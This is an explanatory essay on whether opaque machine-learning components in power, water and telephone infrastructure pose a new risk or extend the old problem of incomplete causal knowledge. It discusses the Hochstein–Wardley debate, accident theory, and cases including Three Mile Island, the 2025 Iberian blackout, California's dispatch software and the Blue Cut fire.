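# Opaque AI in critical infrastructure: a new kind of risk, or the old problem of incomplete causal knowledge?

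## What is the dispute about?

Electricity grids, water systems, railways, telephone networks and hospitals run on technology that no single person fully understands. Their operators are now adding machine-learning software that forecasts demand, recommends actions or adjusts equipment. Often even the developers of this software cannot trace why it produced a particular output. People who work on complex technology disagree about whether this creates a safety risk that is new to infrastructure or is one more gap in knowledge that was always incomplete.

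### An argument about software

Both views appeared in February 2026, in a blog post and the comments under it. The post, Lorin Hochstein's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026), takes its main example from Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT. Bucciarelli once heard a sociologist complain that fewer than 20 percent of Americans know how their telephone works, and wondered whether the sociologist knew. A full answer would cover the physics of the handset, but also how long-distance calls are routed, how echoes are suppressed, how rival companies share one network, and what repair crews do at the top of the pole. Hochstein, a software engineer, thinks programmers are in the same position with the chips and operating systems their code runs on. He wrote that our knowledge of such technology "will always be partial, at best", and he thinks AI makes this old problem worse.

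Simon Wardley, a writer on technology strategy, answered in the comments that no individual ever needed to understand the entire chain. An executive does not read code, but the chief technology officer can, the engineering managers used to write it, and senior developers review the work of juniors. In Wardley's words, "the executive is outsourcing attention, comprehension still remains in the chain". When a language model writes the code, he argued, people delegate comprehension too. The model can give them a plausible explanation, but nobody knows the reasoning behind the code. Wardley granted that companies often struggle to recover an understanding of their older systems, but maintained that they still manage it.

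Another commenter, Peter Ludemann, told a story that fits both men's arguments. In 1977 he worked on an early digital telephone switch. His team could not capture a century of analogue telephone engineering in its tidy design, so the company lent them a veteran engineer called George. All day, programmers went to his office, described an odd sequence of signals between two old devices, and asked what happened next. George worked out the answer or looked it up in his binders, and the programmers added it to the code. The story fits Hochstein's argument because nobody on the project knew the whole telephone system, and Wardley's because somebody could still find the answers to the programmers' questions.

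So Hochstein and Wardley are partly addressing different questions. Hochstein's examples show that no one person understands the whole system, but they leave open whether each part has someone who understands it. Wardley's claim is about the parts, and he offers no evidence of how often the chain leads to a George.

They were arguing about software, but their positions also apply to a power grid's control room. The operator, who runs the grid in real time, relies on protective relays, devices that disconnect a line when they detect a fault. She has probably never seen the calculations behind their settings. Hochstein's view implies that a forecasting program she cannot explain is just one more of the many things she already could not explain. On Wardley's view, the program differs from the relay. If the relay trips for no obvious reason, she can call the protection engineer who calculated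 its settings, and the engineer can call the manufacturer. If the program gives a strange forecast, the same calls may end with a supplier who has test results and a file of numbers but cannot explain the forecast.

The argument changes somewhat when it is applied to infrastructure. A programmer with enough time can read code written by a language model and work out what it does. A machine-learning program inside a controller contains no such text, so Wardley's worry applies more strongly there. But infrastructure can also have physical safeguards that few software companies have, such as a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever commands the software has sent.

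Much of the disagreement is about whether good checks on a system's behaviour can replace an understanding of how it works. In *Wardley Was Right*, Christo Zietsman describes raising this question with Wardley about code written by AI agents. Zietsman first proposed writing the requirements as automated tests, so that nobody would need to read software that passed them. He later changed his mind, but the question remains open for infrastructure.

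### The terms

*Critical infrastructure* means systems such as electricity, water, transport, communications and health care, whose failure would seriously harm society. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* takes the United States definition from Presidential Policy Directive 21, which covers physical and virtual assets whose failure would threaten national security, economic stability, or public health or safety.

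The *technical core* is the machinery and processes that do an organisation's main work, as distinct from the people and rules around them. The term comes from the sociologist James Thompson, who argued in *Organizations in Action* (1967) that a rational organisation tries to remove as much uncertainty as it can from its core. Kamps and Pólos rebuilt his argument in formal logic in *Reducing Uncertainty* (1999). In their version, an organisation judges its core by technical performance and tries to reduce uncertainty in any part it judges this way, so it tries to reduce every uncertainty in the core. The argument does not show that it succeeds.

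Thompson's methods for protecting the core apply easily to a power company. It keeps reserves, evens out demand, forecasts what it cannot even out, and, if all that fails, rations supply by cutting customers off in turn. These methods deal with uncertainty from outside, but a machine-learning program in the core can add uncertainty from within.

Thompson did not, however, say that organisations normally understand their cores. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists several propositions about what happens when knowledge of cause and effect is incomplete. Organisations then assess a unit by whether it follows the rules, fills its quota or has the confidence of the units it works with. Individuals who think they know too little to handle the uncertainty they face try to avoid using their own discretion. Organisation theory was already treating incomplete knowledge as an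 ordinary condition in 1967, which gives Hochstein some support.

*Causal knowledge* is knowledge of what produces what in a system, good enough to predict the effect of an intervention. A power grid operator who has noticed that a certain alarm tends to come before an outage knows a correlation. If she also knows that opening a particular breaker will shift the load onto two neighbouring lines, and roughly how much each will take, she has causal knowledge and can act on it.

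A *learned model* is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data rather than from rules someone wrote. A model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand starts as a long formula with perhaps a million adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to arbitrary values. The developers enter the temperature, date and recent demand for some past day, and the formula returns, say, 900 megawatts when the true figure was 1,000. A training procedure then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and moves it a little in that direction. After many repetitions over many past days, the forecasts come close to the recorded demand. Nobody writes down that hot afternoons raise demand because people switch on air conditioning. The effect of heat on the forecast is spread over a large share of the parameters, each of which also affects the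 forecast in other ways. An engineer can print out every parameter and see that one is 0.083. It has that value because, together with all the others, it made past errors small.

A relay, by contrast, might be set to open a breaker when the current passes 1,200 amperes. Somebody chose that limit, perhaps because the line overheats above it, and can defend the choice. How hard a model is to understand depends on its size as well as on whether it was trained. Anybody in the company can read a learned demand formula with three fitted parameters, one of them the extra megawatts per degree of heat. Not all training uses a record of right answers. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also describes reinforcement learning, in which a system arrives at rules for making decisions by trial and error.

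An *AI component* is a learned model together with the software that connects it to an infrastructure's decisions or equipment. A system is *opaque* to a person if that person cannot find out why it produced a given output, so the same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another.

### Who lacks the knowledge

The operator is the person who most often lacks causal knowledge of the equipment, because she works under time pressure and did not design it. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* claims that companies often build AI into their workflows before operators fully understand how it works. That may well be true, but it was presumably also true of a lot of older equipment, and training or a call to the engineering department can sometimes close the gap.

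The infrastructure company's own engineers may be no better placed. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, and why. A company can fix the first two gaps with better logs, but logs will not explain why the system acted as it did.

Suppliers often know things that they do not share, because of trade secrecy or because nobody asked. A contract can require them to disclose what they know, but it does not help if the supplier also lacks the knowledge.

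In the last case, everyone lacks the knowledge, including researchers. Practitioners writing in ACM Queue in 2025 described the general understanding of what goes on inside models as "Dark Ages level". Wardley's argument depends on this case, because if only the operator or the company lacks the knowledge, someone else in the chain still has it, and the problem is getting access to it. Infrastructure companies have faced that problem many times.

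### What the AI component does

How much this matters depends on what the component does. In *forecasting*, it predicts a quantity, and people or conventional software decide how to respond. Santee Cooper, an electricity company in South Carolina, is working with Google on such forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. A bad forecast can still do harm, for instance by leaving too few power stations ready for a cold morning, but only if people or software act on it.

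In *advising*, the component recommends an action and the operator accepts or refuses it. For example, Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme, funds tools meant to support grid operators in real time. To decide well, the operator needs some grounds for refusing a recommendation, and opacity can take those away.

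A component that *acts within limits* controls equipment directly, inside boundaries that engineers have fixed in advance. For example, a water company might let a learned model set the speed of its pumps, while a separate and much simpler controller watches the pressure and takes over if it leaves a permitted range. The company doesn't have to understand each change of speed, but it does have to know which pressures the pipes can bear and how fast the simple controller must react. Larson's *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (2026) presents a similar view from Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, who holds that AI in power plants depends on trusted control. His company sells control systems, so it has an interest in the answer, but that doesn't change the engineering argument.

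An *agent* receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. The clearest proposal again comes from software. Hochstein's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* discusses Boris Tane's suggestion that AI agents should respond first when an online service breaks down, repairing what they can and calling a human only for something truly novel. In a telephone network, such an agent would receive an alarm, investigate by querying the switches, then reroute traffic and restart equipment in whatever order it chose. Engineers can list the permitted pump speeds beforehand, but they would find it much harder to list every sequence of individually harmless steps that might together bring down a network.

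Components that do the same job can differ in how opaque they are. A forecast, for example, may come from the three-parameter formula or from a model with billions of parameters. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) note in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that some infrastructure uses of AI, such as scanning security logs for anomalies, go back to the 1990s. They associate newer generative models, which produce text and other content, with particular difficulty in interpreting how a model processes its inputs and explaining its outputs.

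### What "new" could mean

People who call the risk new may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

One claim is that learned models bring a new kind of ignorance. Applied to infrastructure, Wardley's position is that people who did not understand a system could once find someone who did, but nobody understands a learned model. This position would fail if engineers had long been running equipment whose behaviour nobody, including the manufacturer, could explain. Even then, the ignorance might be new in some other respect, a possibility philosophers have examined in detail.

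A different claim is *the failure of old safeguards*. Infrastructure companies cope with what they do not know through safeguards such as testing, backup equipment, and trust in designs with a long record of good service. Each rests on assumptions about how equipment behaves, and a learned model may break those assumptions even if the ignorance is of a familiar kind. HSToday's *The Institutional Blind Spot* similarly argues that institutions judge AI with frameworks meant for systems whose behaviour is "predictable, proportional, and transparent". If Hochstein is right about the older systems, they did not fully fit that description. But a safeguard that worked well for equipment that was only fairly predictable could still be useless for a learned model.

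The remaining claim is only that there is *more risk*. Suppose that each AI component fails dangerously once in 200 years. A company with 20 of them can expect one such failure a decade, and a company with 2,000 can expect ten a year, even though the failures are of the same kind and the safeguards work equally well. Hochstein concedes something like this when he says that AI makes an old situation worse.

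An old kind of risk can still be a large one. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the spread of AI through infrastructure to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They see the same pattern repeating with higher stakes, and they want action soon, before the choices become too expensive to reverse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also starts from precedent but takes a more relaxed position. It groups AI with electricity and the internet as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs.

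The three claims also call for different remedies. If the amount of risk is greater, companies need to do more of the inspection and maintenance they already do, and somewhat limit how many components they install. If old safeguards fail, engineers have to design new ones. If the ignorance is of a new kind, these remedies may not be enough, and a company might have to keep learned models out of certain jobs until researchers understand them better.

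## How well did operators understand their systems before machine learning?

Hochstein's telephone example does not show whether each part of a system has someone who understands it. Three scholars who studied accidents in nuclear plants, aircraft and other hazardous technology make a stronger case for his view. All three concluded that people do not fully understand such technology, though they identified different gaps.

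### Perrow, Weick and Downer

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified technologies by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. On an assembly line, a stoppage at one station holds up the next, and everyone can see why. In a chemical plant, a leak in one unit may disable a seemingly unrelated one because the two share a cooling pipe or stand side by side. Perrow called interactions of the second kind complex, and defined them as unfamiliar or unexpected sequences that are "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible". In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that operators have no time to stop and think. Perrow argued that technologies with complex interactions and tight coupling will have some accidents however good their staff are. He called these *normal accidents* because they follow from the design, though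 they may be very rare.

Perrow used the word "immediately" in his definition, and he was writing about what operators can work out while an accident unfolds. Much of his book consists of explanations that investigators put together afterwards.

In *Technology as Equivoque* (1990), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick described technology as an equivoque, something that allows several plausible interpretations. The operator of an automated plant sees the process only through displays, and uses them to build a picture of what is happening inside the pipes. Weick therefore treated the technology as two processes, the physical one and the one she imagines, and she can base her actions only on the second. If the two no longer match, an action that makes sense for the imagined plant can damage the real one. The next readings are then even harder to interpret, because they partly reflect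 her own intervention.

Perrow and Weick both allow that someone else, perhaps the designer, may understand the equipment perfectly well, but the sociologist John Downer rules this out. In a 2011 article, he examined Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage while flying between two Hawaiian islands in April 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane.

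Boeing's engineers expected the aircraft's skin to crack. They fitted straps inside it so that a growing crack would turn at a strap, open a small flap and let the cabin air out harmlessly. They also put a section of fuselage through twice as many pressurisations as they expected in the aircraft's working life. But they assumed there would be one main crack in otherwise sound metal. On the Aloha aircraft, the glue between overlapping panels had failed, which shifted the load onto the rivets, and tiny cracks had grown from many neighbouring rivet holes. These cracks joined up and ran straight past the straps.

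Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, meaning an accident caused by a false belief that engineers had good reasons to hold at the time. He thinks that more care cannot eliminate such accidents. Every test differs from real use in countless ways, so engineers have to rely on a theory, which may be wrong, to decide which differences they can ignore.

His main example doesn't fit the definition neatly, however. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the airline's maintenance programme, which had failed to find the damage. Boeing had warned airlines about these joints years before, and regulators had ordered inspections of some of the joints in 1987. So people knew that the glue could fail and that cracks could follow, but they wrongly believed that the damage would stay local.

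### Three Mile Island

Perrow's central example was the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, so the pressure in its cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened, as the designers intended, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. Its fuel still gave off a lot of heat from radioactive decay.

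Backup pumps started, but their water did not reach the steam generators, because maintenance workers had left two valves closed. Operators discovered this after about eight minutes. They took much longer to discover that the relief valve had stuck open and that cooling water was pouring out through it. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that held it open. When the light went out, operators thought the valve had closed. No instrument on the panel measured the valve's position.

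No instrument measured the depth of water in the reactor, either. Operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, which was normally a good guide. But the relief valve was on top of the pressuriser. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The gauge therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so when emergency pumps automatically began to inject water, they cut the flow.

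This would have been the right response if the plant had contained too much water, as they believed, but it instead helped to uncover the fuel. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell far behind. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve behind the stuck one, and about half of the reactor core melted.

The essay *High reliability organizations* quotes Perrow as saying, "The system caused the accident, not the operators". It contrasts him with the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, who has studied the same kind of accident but is more confident that better engineering and organisation can prevent it.

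The history of this accident gives grounds for her confidence. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. There, too, the level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and operators cut the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote that operators needed clearer instructions for this situation. Wardley's chain of comprehension did lead to someone like George, who had put the answer in writing. But the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the company had not passed his advice on to its customers, so it never reached the operators in the control room.

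### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a better test of what engineers know today. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate, and the panel published its final report in March 2026. In ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel called it the first blackout driven by excessive voltage.

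Grid companies control voltage mainly through *reactive power*, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. High-voltage lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltages tend to rise at those times.

Shortly after noon, and again about a quarter of an hour later, power on the grid began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France applied the standard remedies by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting some lines. The swings died down, but each line now carried less current, and the voltage rose. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that when the voltage dipped during the swings, operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, which they could reconnect only by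 hand. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use.

During the next minute, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. They therefore absorbed less as their output fell, and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 protective equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 1,655 megawatts disconnected between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18. These plants had also been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused more losses. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France had disconnected, and the grid collapsed a few seconds later.

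The automatic defences worked as their designers intended and did not help. Engineers had built them mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and the remedy for a shortage is to cut off customers. On a grid with too high a voltage, this can make things worse, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). (EPRI, an American research institute, did this work for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain and so have an interest in where the blame falls.)

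Routine checks had not revealed the danger. The trade site Digital Substation reports that, by the grid companies' calculations that morning, the system was "N-1 secure", meaning it could lose any single line or generator and keep running. A section of the final report, which a Spanish law blog reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), shows that the oscillations before the blackout met none of the criteria in Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents. Even the final rise in voltage did not count as a violation in Spain, because the voltage stayed more than 10 percent above its nominal value for 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30. Grid companies use the scale to report incidents, not as an alarm, but the threshold suggests that the scale's designers had slower problems in mind.

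The engineers had not prepared for high voltage to cause a fast chain of disconnections, or for the measures used to damp oscillations to help start one. They also had very little information about rooftop solar panels. Many small solar systems seem to have switched off as the voltage rose, but the investigators had to infer this from two inverter manufacturers' data. Power Magazine also mentions 208 megawatts of small wind and solar plants that reduced their output or disconnected for reasons that remain unknown.

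Much else about the blackout was familiar. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that conditions that day "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Spain's grid company had already recognised that renewable plants needed to help control voltage, and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. EPRI reports that voltage in Spain repeatedly breached limits before 2025. The panel noted that the root causes resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. At the press briefing, Damián Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, said that voltage control "isn't about high technology", according to Science Media Centre Spain.

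Engineers knew about most of the contributing factors but had not foreseen how they would combine, which is close to what Perrow described. Eleven months after the blackout, the panel could use the records to say which interventions would have worked, which is causal knowledge in the full sense. In its simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

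### California's dispatch software

Valves and power lines at least follow known physics. Conventional software adds rules that people invented, and operators in California lost track of some of those rules.

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. Generation has to match demand at every moment, and until 2004 dispatchers did much of the balancing by judgement. A dispatcher worked out how many megawatts the grid would be short, or have to spare, over the next ten minutes. She had to consider such things as how long each plant took to start and how fast it could change its output. A colleague then chose which plants to call on.

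On 1 October 2004 the company switched to the Real-Time Market Application (RTMA), a program that calculated every five minutes the cheapest set of instructions that would balance the grid over the next two hours, within the physical limits of the plants and lines. CAISO's *Real Time Market Performance* (2006), written by the company's market monitors, explains that dispatchers could now influence the result mainly through the *load bias*, a number they could add to or subtract from the program's projection of how much balancing energy the grid would need.

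Paul Schulman, a political scientist who has studied the CAISO control room, reports in *Transitioning to Autonomy* (2015) that the program's errors were obvious at first. In one case it dispatched 5 million megawatts, more than a hundred times the highest demand CAISO had ever recorded. Later errors were harder to spot, and operators could no longer understand the logic of some dispatches. Plant owners complained that their instructions kept changing.

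The operators worked around RTMA's errors by altering the load forecast it used. If RTMA was about to call on 300 megawatts and an experienced dispatcher thought the grid would need 400, she could raise the forecast by 100 megawatts, and the program would produce roughly the instructions she wanted. The software engineers studied these workarounds and used them to tune the program. The operators knew enough about the grid to show the engineers where RTMA went wrong, though they did not know why.

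CAISO's monitors gave a less dramatic account, in which the load bias was a feature that the designers had provided and dispatchers used it mainly to keep fast-responding plants free for sudden imbalances. CAISO wanted them to use it in no more than 40 percent of five-minute intervals, and they roughly kept to that after January 2005. But some of the other uses the monitors listed support Schulman's version, because they involved dispatchers knowing something about the grid that was missing from the software. Dispatchers also corrected for forecasts that lagged behind events, for faulty measurements, and for temporary limits on power plants that the program did not model.

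CAISO's *Market Monitoring Report* (2006) told the company's board that RTMA's performance was consistent with its design objectives. This is compatible with what Schulman's operators said, because a program can work as designed and still baffle its users.

With some effort, the monitors could explain even strange behaviour. Late one evening in June 2005, the price of electricity was $159 per megawatt-hour for five minutes and then fell to $71, although the need for extra power had grown. The monitors traced this to how quickly the power plants could increase their output. The cheap plants could not do so fast enough in the first five minutes, so RTMA used an expensive plant that could. Five minutes later the cheap plants had caught up.

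They found a real flaw the same way. RTMA worked on the assumption that a plant that strayed from its schedule would soon return to it. Many did not, including hydroelectric plants that depended on river flow. This assumption and a badly designed payment rule led to excessive charges, which the company put at $33.6 million before it applied to change the rule in March 2005. Staff identified the flaw fairly quickly but took until late March to install a correction.

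RTMA was therefore opaque to many operators, but people had written its rules, and others could read them, compare them with the records and find the one that was wrong.

*Market Analysis Report for October 2004* (Sheffrin, 2004), a report to CAISO's board, describes RTMA as one phase of a larger project, the Market Redesign and Technology Upgrade (MRTU). The full system went live in 2009 and automated a market for the next day's electricity, with about 3,000 pricing points across the grid. Its designers tried to capture operators' experience by writing down how operators had handled past problems as "if … then" rules. Schulman regards this as an attempt to replace operators' thinking, whereas RTMA had at least partly supplemented it.

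CAISO introduced MRTU all at once, so it was hard to reverse any one part that caused trouble. One operator told Schulman that a difference of a single megawatt, "beyond the detectability of the operator", could now have large effects. MRTU responded faster than the old system, but people needed longer to work out why a dispatch had gone wrong. Schulman also reports a comment that MRTU squeezed every megawatt out of the grid, which left operators nothing to help out with except their reserves. His evidence is about how hard operators had to work to keep the grid reliable, and he does not name any blackout that resulted.

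### The Blue Cut fire

Operators at CAISO knew about their new program and could watch what it did, but during the Blue Cut fire they discovered software they had never had reason to think about. On 16 August 2016, the fire burned near high-voltage lines in the mountains east of Los Angeles, and smoke and heat caused a series of short circuits. After one of them, solar plants with nothing wrong with them cut their output by nearly 1,200 megawatts.

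Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels to the grid's alternating current. An inverter's software measures the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second in North America, and disconnects the plant if the frequency falls too low. A short circuit can make the voltage wave jump abruptly, and software that calculates the frequency from a very small piece of the wave can then get a badly wrong answer for an instant. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, found in an investigation that some inverters had calculated a frequency below 57 cycles per second and disconnected at once, although the true frequency never fell below about 59.9.

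This accounted for about 700 megawatts. Most of the rest came from inverters that stopped supplying current when the voltage briefly dipped. Their designers had intended this response, but many grid planners and operators did not know about it.

The programmers' method for measuring frequency worked well on a smooth wave, so nobody had a reason to doubt it in normal operation, but it caused the loss of hundreds of megawatts during an ordinary short circuit. The event was fairly close to Downer's epistemic accidents, although a test with a realistic short circuit would probably have exposed the mistake. Once engineers had found the cause, the repair was simple. The manufacturer added a delay so that a false reading lasting a fraction of a second would no longer disconnect the plant. When another fire disturbed the Californian grid in October 2017, about 900 megawatts of solar power dropped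 out, but NERC found no repeat of the frequency error. The inverters had other problems, including disconnections caused by brief voltage spikes.

### Schulman's objection

Schulman (2021) strongly disputes the idea that infrastructure companies don't understand their systems, though his account of RTMA may seem to put him on Perrow's side. The most reliable of these companies are high reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious failures. Schulman argues that their technology is "well-understood on the basis of physical principles and long operational experience". Power grid operators, for example, know how frequency and voltage will change if they raise a plant's output or reroute power. This lets everyone in the control room agree on which actions would be errors. A company that did not understand its core technology would have trouble recognising a mistake.

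The record of these organisations supports his argument. Nuclear plants and air traffic control centres do dangerous work every day and rarely have a catastrophe. Luck is a poor explanation for this, and people probably could not manage it without knowing a great deal about cause and effect.

Schulman also thinks that "deep" uncertainty is very rarely the main cause of a major infrastructure accident. Managers of infrastructure organisations worry more about the *unknown known*, something that a colleague knows but has not told the right person, or that anyone could have worked out with some thought. He counts Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill among the disasters that came from errors of this kind. The Davis-Besse warning supports him on Three Mile Island. Chernobyl also fits his account, because Soviet specialists had known since 1983 that inserting the control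 rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but the operators had not learned how dangerous this could be.

He replies to Downer that engineers can break uncertainty down into questions, such as whether a sensor is accurate, whether an assumption in a model is wrong, or whether they have left something out. Each question helps them look for particular errors. Good organisations accept that they will not find every answer. One maintenance manager at a nuclear plant told his supervisors not to let their crews believe that "we've thought of everything". Operators can also treat the lack of an answer as a warning, and stop the plant in conditions that nobody has studied.

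This is a good answer to anyone who thinks incomplete knowledge makes reliable operation impossible, but it is weaker as a claim about how much people knew. "Could have known" can mean two different things. Before Three Mile Island, an engineer had described the problem in writing. Before the Iberian blackout, engineers had the physics and the computer models to simulate a rapid cascade of overvoltage, but they would have had to pick that combination of events from an enormous number of others. Almost any accident that investigators can explain with existing science was knowable in the second sense. Downer could accept that and still say the engineers' beliefs had been reasonable at the time.

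Schulman himself limits his claim to a small group of organisations with mature technology and strong public support for safety, many of which can go offline when conditions look dangerous. He expects that growing links between electricity, water, communications and transport may bring surprises that no single organisation can analyse. He had already treated CAISO as a special case in his 2015 slides. Formal knowledge covers the behaviour of the system at a classic high reliability organisation, but conditions on a grid vary far more, so operators there also depend on experience, tacit knowledge and improvisation.

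Todd La Porte, a Berkeley political scientist who helped found the study of high-reliability organisations, described them in a 1996 article as having exceptional technical competence and continually looking for improvements. In 1991, he and Paula Consolini had explained that such organisations cannot rely on ordinary trial and error alone, because one serious error could destroy them. They have to understand most hazards before they meet them. But exceptional competence does not require complete knowledge, and an organisation that believed its knowledge was complete would have little reason to keep looking for improvements.

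### How much of the premise survives

Operators were already running systems they did not fully understand before machine learning. They have long had to act on readings and instructions that they could not interpret in the time available, and in California ordinary software alone put them in that position. A forecast they cannot explain is therefore not a new problem for them. Engineers and manufacturers also had an incomplete understanding, though to a lesser degree, and have repeatedly misjudged how familiar parts would behave in combination.

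These cases do not show that infrastructure companies routinely relied on components that nobody could explain even with time and good records. Investigators traced the water level at Three Mile Island to steam, and the loss of solar power during the Blue Cut fire largely to a correctable error in a calculation. Some questions about the Iberian blackout are still open, but mostly because nobody had recorded the necessary data. The cases therefore support fairly well Wardley's claim that someone in the chain used to understand the system, if we count investigators who worked out the cause after the accident.

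This does not yet prove that learned models bring a new kind of ignorance, because a similar investigation of a learned model might also succeed. The claim that AI will defeat old safeguards is also hard to test, because safeguards can fail without it. Spain's automatic defences failed to stop a danger that their designers had not planned for, and investigators explained why without attributing the failure to AI. If a safeguard fails after a company installs an AI component, anyone who blames the component will have to show that the safeguard would have worked without it.

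## How do operators stay reliable without full understanding?

Operators keep the power on almost all the time, even though they cannot explain everything their equipment does. They do this partly by keeping the system in conditions they know. They can also rely on designs that have worked for years in real use.

### Working within known limits

Emery Roe, a policy analyst, studied CAISO's control room with Schulman over several years. Their book *High Reliability Management* (2008) describes operators who did not have a complete theory of the grid. In *Reliability and Risk* (2016), Roe and Schulman think it unlikely that any single formal model could cover everything an infrastructure does, partly because companies replace its parts at different times and so run old and new equipment side by side. Operators rely on experience to handle what the models leave out.

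Operators do know a fairly small set of *control variables* well. These are the things they can change to move the system from one state to another. On a grid, they include the output of power plants and the routes that power takes. An air traffic controller can change the speed, direction and altitude of each aircraft. In *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability* (2017), Roe and Schulman point out that an operator can quickly undo one instruction with another, whereas company policies tend to stay in place.

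Feedback reduces how much an operator has to know. If the grid's frequency is falling, she needs to know that more generation will raise it and roughly how much to call for, but not why it fell. If she orders too much, she will soon see the frequency rise too far and can take some back. The method depends on a quick response from the grid and an accurate gauge.

Operators also treat some events as ones that must never happen, such as a mid-air collision, a release of radiation or the uncontrolled collapse of a grid. Schulman calls these *precluded events* and distinguishes them from ordinary risks, which companies manage by estimating probabilities. Two 100-year floods in consecutive years may be bad luck rather than evidence of a wrong estimate, but a manager willing to reason that way about a reactor could not run it to the standard the public expects. Roe, in *Reliable Infrastructure*,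 similarly argues that operators cannot trade reliability against cost when people need the service. Nobody can reduce the probability of a disaster to zero, so precluding an event is best understood as a rule about priorities. For example, CAISO will deliberately cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

Once engineers agree on the event to prevent, they can work backwards to its *precursors*, conditions that are not yet failures but tend to lead to one. Some are physical, such as an unusually high temperature, a dead sensor or the closed valves at Three Mile Island. Others concern people. Schulman mentions noisy control rooms, overloaded operators and departments that have stopped trusting each other. He complains that many risk assessments list causes such as "incorrect operation", which are too vague for anyone to look for.

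Sometimes operators see no known precursor but do not recognise the situation they are in. Power grid operators and air traffic controllers call this *unstudied conditions*, meaning system states that no earlier analysis or experience covers. A controller who says she is in unstudied conditions can close a section of airspace, and a reactor operator can shut down the plant. Neither has to show that an accident is likely, and their organisations accept that some closures and shutdowns will prove unnecessary.

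This is a clever way to handle the unknown because it makes ignorance a reason to act, but somebody has to notice the ignorance first. The operators at Three Mile Island thought they had a familiar problem, and on the morning of the Iberian blackout the routine calculations showed a secure grid. A grid also can't simply stop, as a reactor can. *Systems that Should Have Failed* (de Bruijne and van Eeten, 2007) reports that operators in electricity and telecommunications faced conditions that had not been studied more often after governments broke up the old monopolies. They had to improvise to keep the systems running, and to learn when not to follow procedure.

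### The four performance modes

In *Making the Most of Mess*, Roe (2013) sorts control room work into four *performance modes*, according to how unpredictable conditions are and how many options the operators have. He and Schulman developed the modes from their research at CAISO. The California electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 provides good examples, though assigning an event to a mode is partly a matter of judgement.

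On a quiet day, with plenty of power plants available, operators work *just-in-case*, keeping spare capacity ready to replace whatever fails. The main danger in this mode is complacency. *The Resilient Organization* (Boin and van Eeten, 2013) reports that CAISO had to keep an operating reserve of 7 percent, which is 2,100 megawatts when customers are using 30,000. If a 1,000-megawatt plant trips, the operator replaces its output from the reserve and leaves the cause for later.

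When conditions are volatile but operators still have many options, they work *just-in-time*, putting a solution together as they go. During the crisis, power companies held back generation to raise prices. One CAISO employee told researchers about days with a forecast of 42,000 megawatts and only 32,000 scheduled by the morning. The real-time market was designed to supply only about the last 1 percent. Boin and van Eeten report that operators contacted the power companies off the record, although this was illegal, and told them how bad things were. They also warned neighbouring grids that a collapse would spread, and some of these offered power they had been keeping for themselves. Analysts came into the control room and adapted their planning models to compare the options in real time. This worked most days, at very high prices, but people handling so many things at once can easily misjudge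 something.

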